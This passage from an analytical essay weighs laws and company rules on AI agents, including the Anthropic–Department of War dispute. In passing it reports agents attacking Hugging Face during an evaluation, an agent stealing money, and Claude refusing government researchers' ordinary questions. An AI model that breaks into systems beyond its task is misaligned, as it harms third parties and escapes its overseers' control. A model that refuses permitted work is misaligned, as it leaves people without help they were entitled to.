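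Under such a law, Commerce probably couldn't have repeated the June order by sending a letter. If Anthropic is right that the Amazon bypass revealed only minor flaws, Commerce would also have lost in court. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against arbitrary orders, but a threshold this high would also protect Anthropic from orders that might be justified, such as one issued after an agent stole $300 million.

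Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees some openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

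Trump has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord isn't legally enforceable, and none of these measures involves checking customers' identities.

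### What if a law required every user to prove their identity?

Lawmakers who want to go further could require providers to verify users, restrict certain capabilities, keep logs or enforce their own policies. Verifying every user is the simplest of these rules to write but probably the worst value. If a document check costs $1, a provider with 200 million users would spend $200 million on the first round. Most of those users only want help with tasks like cooking or homework, and each would have to trust another company with a copy of their passport.

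A law could instead require checks only for API customers and intermediaries, which would cost much less and cover many of the people who build agents. But the travel firm's account would still send requests from thousands of strangers, and making the firm identify them all would bring back most of the cost and the privacy risk.

Criminals could also turn to other models. When Anthropic repeated the tests from Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit. An American identity rule wouldn't have kept that capability from anyone who could use Kimi. The R Street Institute argues more generally that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and software has few.

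American courts might also object to mandatory user verification. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people request communist mail from abroad before the post office would deliver it. A law that made adults show a passport before reading a model's answers would raise a similar problem. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld age checks on pornographic websites, but it relied on the state's power to keep sexual material from children. Such a check is harder to justify for someone asking a model about tax law.

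The government could argue that a model's output isn't anyone's speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if courts accepted the government's argument, they would still have to decide whether users have a right to receive the output or to ask questions anonymously.

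### Restricting only dangerous capabilities

A law could require vetting only for users who want named capabilities, such as writing working exploits for unpatched software or redesigning a virus to spread more easily. Far fewer people would have to prove their identity, and the provider could also check what work they do. If 50,000 people needed this access and a thorough check cost $100 each, vetting them all would cost $5 million, a small fraction of the cost of checking 200 million passports.

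It is hard to decide which requests to block. Anthropic deliberately has its cyber classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. If the law punished only dangerous answers, providers would have a reason to widen the margin further, and many of the additional blocked requests would come from ordinary programmers.

Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a way to score bypasses of a model's safeguards, which could help lawmakers choose what to restrict. One criterion is how far the bypass takes a user beyond widely available tools. A capability that any downloaded model provides would score low, and requiring user vetting for it would mostly inconvenience honest users. Any list of restrictions would need frequent review, because open-weight models keep improving and may make a useful restriction useless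 within a year. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that Commerce could publish technical thresholds for export controls, so companies know in advance which models concern it.

This kind of law also has a better chance against a free-speech challenge because it is narrower. It would be easiest to defend if it restricted what an agent does, such as breaking into a server, and hardest if it restricted explanations of how break-ins work. Much of what a coding agent produces falls in between, since exploit code both conveys how an attack works and can be run to carry it out.

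### Keeping logs

If an agent attacks a company overnight, investigators will want to see what its user asked for and which actions the model requested. Storing this information is cheap. Suppose an agent sends 500 requests a day, each with 50,000 tokens of text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

500 × 50,000 × 4 bytes = 100 megabytes a day

Six months of logs would take up about 18 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost around 36 cents a month. Screenshots would take up more space, but the provider could save some space by not storing the repeated parts of each conversation.

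The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback. An agent's logs might contain a patient's test results or a company's unreleased code, and someone who broke into the provider's systems could steal them all at once. Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days with Fable 5 so that it could investigate bypasses, and acknowledged that this had "real costs for us with customers". A law could limit logging to the restricted capabilities, so a hospital could keep its zero-retention agreement for ordinary work.

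A logging law would also need to limit police access. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that let officials read people's logged prompts on demand would probably fail for the same reason. It might also discourage people from asking lawful questions about sensitive subjects.

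The provider's logs also don't cover a script that keeps running after the model has written it, or an open-weight model on someone's own machine. A law could require the business that runs an agent to keep records too, as the EU will do for high-risk systems, but a criminal would delete those records.

### Making providers enforce their own policies

A law could also let the provider write its own usage policy and penalise it for not enforcing that policy. Honest users would give up little extra privacy, and the cost would depend on what the provider had promised. SB 53 already takes this approach to safety frameworks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to enforce their own restrictions diligently and proportionately. Anthropic publishes a transparency report under that Act, but it's unclear to what extent the Act covers private exchanges with an agent.

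The weakness is that a provider could reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic requires customers to build speed and force limits into some machines that Claude controls. If it had to pay a fine whenever a customer ignored this rule, its lawyers might advise deleting the rule. It would be better to penalise a provider for ignoring violations it knew about or lying about its enforcement than for every violation it missed. Even then, a developer that releases open-weight models could do little about most breaches of its licence.

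A law requiring AI providers to publish their usage policies would probably survive a free-speech challenge. Courts are less likely to uphold laws that make companies explain their views on controversial content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. An AI law that covered only whether a provider followed its published rules on hacking or automated hiring would be easier to defend.

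Lawmakers could set a minimum list of prohibited uses to stop providers from weakening their policies. But lawmakers would then be writing part of the policy themselves, and a longer list would be more likely to restrict lawful speech.

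## Should companies write these rules, and who can hold them to account?

Lawmakers have left most rules on the use of AI agents to the companies that sell them. When Anthropic requires a letting agency to have a qualified reviewer, it does so without a vote or a regulator's approval. Social media companies were in much the same position a decade earlier, and scholars have already argued at length about their power to make rules.

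In *The New Governors* (2018), the law professor Kate Klonick traced how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter came to regulate their users' speech. They began with vague standards and moved to detailed rules as the number of posts grew. American lawyers on their staff shaped those rules around American ideas of free speech. Klonick thought the companies regulated speech mostly because users would leave a site they found unpleasant, but she found that users had few direct ways to hold the companies to account.

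Robert Gorwa's *What Is Platform Governance?* (2019) distinguishes self-governance, in which a company makes its own rules, from external governance by the state and co-governance, in which outsiders share in the decisions. Usage policies are almost entirely self-governance. Gorwa and Michael Veale extended this work to AI in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), a study of sites where people share models. They argue that a model is harder to moderate than a post because it can both contain harmful content and serve as an open-ended tool.

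AI providers are also harder to hold to account than social media companies. When Facebook removes a post, its author can show it to a journalist, who can compare it with posts that Facebook left up. Most of what a customer does with an AI agent is private, so outsiders rarely learn which requests a provider blocked or how it treated similar customers.

### The case for private rules

Companies can act faster than legislatures. Anthropic's controls for machines took effect five weeks after it announced them, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will start more than three years after the EU adopted the law.

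Companies also know more about their models. *Trust but Verify* argues that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It supports California's approach partly because AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise. But independent experts sometimes join AI companies and lose their independence. One of the paper's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

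A provider's expertise justifies some of its rules better than others. The provider may know how often its agent misjudges a rental application, but it has no special insight into how many wrongful rejections tenants should have to accept.

The third argument is that a company should be free to choose what it sells and to whom. Anthropic bans erotic chats, which are legal in many places, and a customer who wants them can use another company's model. This argument is strong while customers have good alternatives, but it would be weaker if two or three companies had the only capable models and all banned the same lawful use.

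### The case against

A usage policy affects people who never agreed to it. A tenant whom an AI agent rejects has no contract with the provider and no say in its rules. Customers have a contract, but the provider can change the terms, as Anthropic did in 2025 and again in 2026 with its human-review rule.

Anthropic's own interests also shape its rules. Its usage policy bans fraud and malware, which protects the public, but it also bans using Claude's answers to train another model without permission, which mainly protects Anthropic. When a customer breaks either rule, Anthropic investigates, decides on the penalty and hears the appeal.

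These objections matter less for some rules than for others. A ban on testing stolen payment cards hardly needs a separate mandate, because testing them is already a crime. But democracies normally expect elected governments to decide whether an army may use AI to choose targets. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who should make that decision.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

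The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a history of the dispute. In July 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

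In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

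Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying them, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

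The Department's best argument is that a commander has to know before an operation begins whether a tool will work. It feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during fighting, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If an officer has to phone a supplier during a missile attack, that supplier has a kind of veto. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool. Voters also can't replace Amodei the way they can replace a president who misuses military power.

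Anthropic's best argument is that it was telling a buyer what its product couldn't safely do. A crane manufacturer may refuse to certify its crane for lifting people, and a builder who needs to lift people can buy a different machine. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

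The crane comparison works better for weapons than for surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably control a weapon is partly an engineering question, and the answer could change as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law. Until Congress does, a company that refuses such work is making a political choice, though only about its own product.

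The Department probably overstated Anthropic's power over a running operation. Once Claude was on the Department's systems, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. This also made the restrictions weak, because Anthropic might never have found out if an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though she stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law.

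The table compares the rulings. Its account of the appeal draws on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
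| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it responded to the company's refusal of a contract term |
| Did the procedural failures matter? | Yes | No, they were harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the measures | Designation upheld |

The courts interpreted different statutes, so they could disagree about intent without contradicting each other, but they can't both be right about why the government acted. Judge Lin relied partly on the timing of Michael's email and on the government's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model, neither of which fits well with a fear of sabotage. The appeals court deferred more to the government on national security. It also excused the lack of prior notice, partly because the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

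Some of the evidence for calling Anthropic a national security risk seems weak. The appeals court cited an agency where Claude had refused researchers' questions, but such refusals also annoy ordinary customers. Judge Lin's order describes such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

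On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials support the request and warn that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

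For now, the California injunction blocks the government-wide ban, but the Department can exclude Claude from its own contracts. By September, the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the travel firm booked soldiers' flights under a military contract, a contracting officer could tell it to stop using Claude for that work, but it could probably keep using Claude for its other travellers.

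Other public bodies can still buy from Anthropic. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that vetted public-sector security teams could use Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for the US government.

The Department had a reasonable case for choosing a supplier with fewer conditions, but a much weaker one for putting Anthropic's business with everyone else at risk. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Few companies would keep a usage restriction if it could cost them that much, and a smaller company might not survive long enough to win in court.

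### OpenAI's agreement and "any lawful use"

Hegseth had made the Department's demand a general rule before the deadline he gave Anthropic. In a memo of 9 January 2026, he ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in any Department contract for AI services.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department hours after the break with Anthropic. It listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without running into the same problem.

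The Department may have accepted limits from OpenAI that it rejected from Anthropic, perhaps because it trusted OpenAI more or because OpenAI didn't claim a right to approve exceptions. Or OpenAI's limits may forbid only what law and military policy already forbid, which would make them compatible with "any lawful use".

The wording of a surveillance ban could decide what an AI agent may do. Suppose the law lets an agency buy location data from millions of Americans' phones, and the agency wants an agent to work out who attends which church. A ban on *unlawful* surveillance would allow this, but a ban with its own definition of mass surveillance might not. A list of three headings doesn't show which kind of ban applies, so outsiders would need the exact clauses and any definitions they rely on.

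OpenAI claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that other labs had relied mainly on usage policies. The court record partly supports this criticism, since Anthropic's two limits existed only in a contract. According to a press report cited in the case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater". The companies compete for the same customers, so neither is a neutral judge of the other's safeguards.

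In July OpenAI published principles for all its national security and law enforcement work. OpenAI says this work should benefit people, strengthen democratic governance and preserve human judgement when the consequences are serious. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying its role is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The company also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

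OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers to help oversight bodies build the expertise to supervise government use of AI. This could be useful, because a parliamentary committee may have nobody who understands how an agent works. But the committee would then be learning from a company whose contracts it might have to investigate.

### Exceptions the public can't see

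OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to make exceptions to their usage policies, and the military version of Anthropic's policy shows how large an exception can be. Anthropic's public policy bans battlefield management and many kinds of surveillance. It doesn't mention that one government customer could use Claude for offensive cyber operations. The court published that detail because Anthropic sued.

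Some secrecy is justified, since an intelligence agency can't publish how it uses an agent and a security company may not want attackers to know which tools it has. But a provider could disclose how many exceptions it has granted, which rules they relax and what sort of customer received them, without naming anyone. It could report classified exceptions to a congressional committee instead. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits in its usage policy to publishing this information, and without it readers can't tell whether exceptions are rare or normal for large customers.

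### The provider's own agents

A usage policy governs customers, and its penalties, such as suspension, make little sense for the company that wrote it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. A customer whose agents did this could have lost its account, but OpenAI's usage policy has no comparable penalty for OpenAI.

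Other rules still apply to a provider's own agents, including hacking laws and the safety framework that California requires large developers to follow. But outsiders can't invoke these rules as easily as a provider can enforce its contract with a customer, whose account it can close the same day.

### Who could check the companies?

A customer's most direct remedy is to appeal, but the provider decides the appeal. Judge Lin ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing its sanctions, which is more than Anthropic's consumer terms promise its customers. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, not private companies, and losing a chatbot account is usually much less serious than losing access to federal contracts. But a business that depends on an agent has a real grievance if it loses access without a hearing.

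Facebook created the Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that began hearing cases in 2020. The company funds it through a trust and agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. A similar panel for AI couldn't hear every appeal, but it could choose cases that raise a common problem, such as bans of whole organisations. It could also examine the evidence in private, so the provider wouldn't have to reveal its detection methods to a possible fraudster. The panel's independence would depend on whether the company could cut its budget or ignore its advice about the rules themselves.

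Transparency reports let outsiders see trends, but the company chooses which categories to report. The reports would be more useful if they broke bans down by reason and counted the exceptions granted, so that outsiders could see how the company treats favoured customers as well as banned ones.

An outside audit can test whether those reports are true. In October OpenAI told California's governor that it supported annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. In November the state's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, a suit OpenAI called unfair. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have settled some factual questions before anyone went to court. But a company that picks and pays its auditor can also replace one that finds too many faults, so it would be better for a regulator to assign auditors. Even a perfect audit of whether a company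 follows its rules would not show whether the rules are good.

Companies can try to improve the rules by asking the public for input. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI system should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on statements by others. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A small model trained on the public constitution did about as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

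The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can write workable principles for a model, but weaker evidence that they can control a company. Anthropic helped decide which statements to remove and how to turn the rest into training principles, and it had no obligation to use the result in its products. The participants were also writing rules for the model's behaviour, not for customers.

Public consultation could still work for a usage policy. A provider could ask tenants, landlords and letting agents how much human review is needed when an AI system rejects a rental application, and publish its reasons if it chose a weaker rule than they recommended. Asking 1,000 people about autonomous weapons would also be informative, but it wouldn't give a company the authority of an elected legislature.

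Competition gives customers another way to hold a provider to account. The Department of War reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of rejecting Anthropic's terms. The travel firm has less bargaining power, but it could also move its assistant to another model if it found a provider's rules unreasonable.

Competition mostly corrects rules that are too strict for paying customers, and does much less to correct rules that are too lax to protect everyone else. If a letting agency moves to a provider that requires no human review, the agency saves money and the provider gains a customer. The applicants the agency rejects didn't choose the provider, so they can't switch to another.
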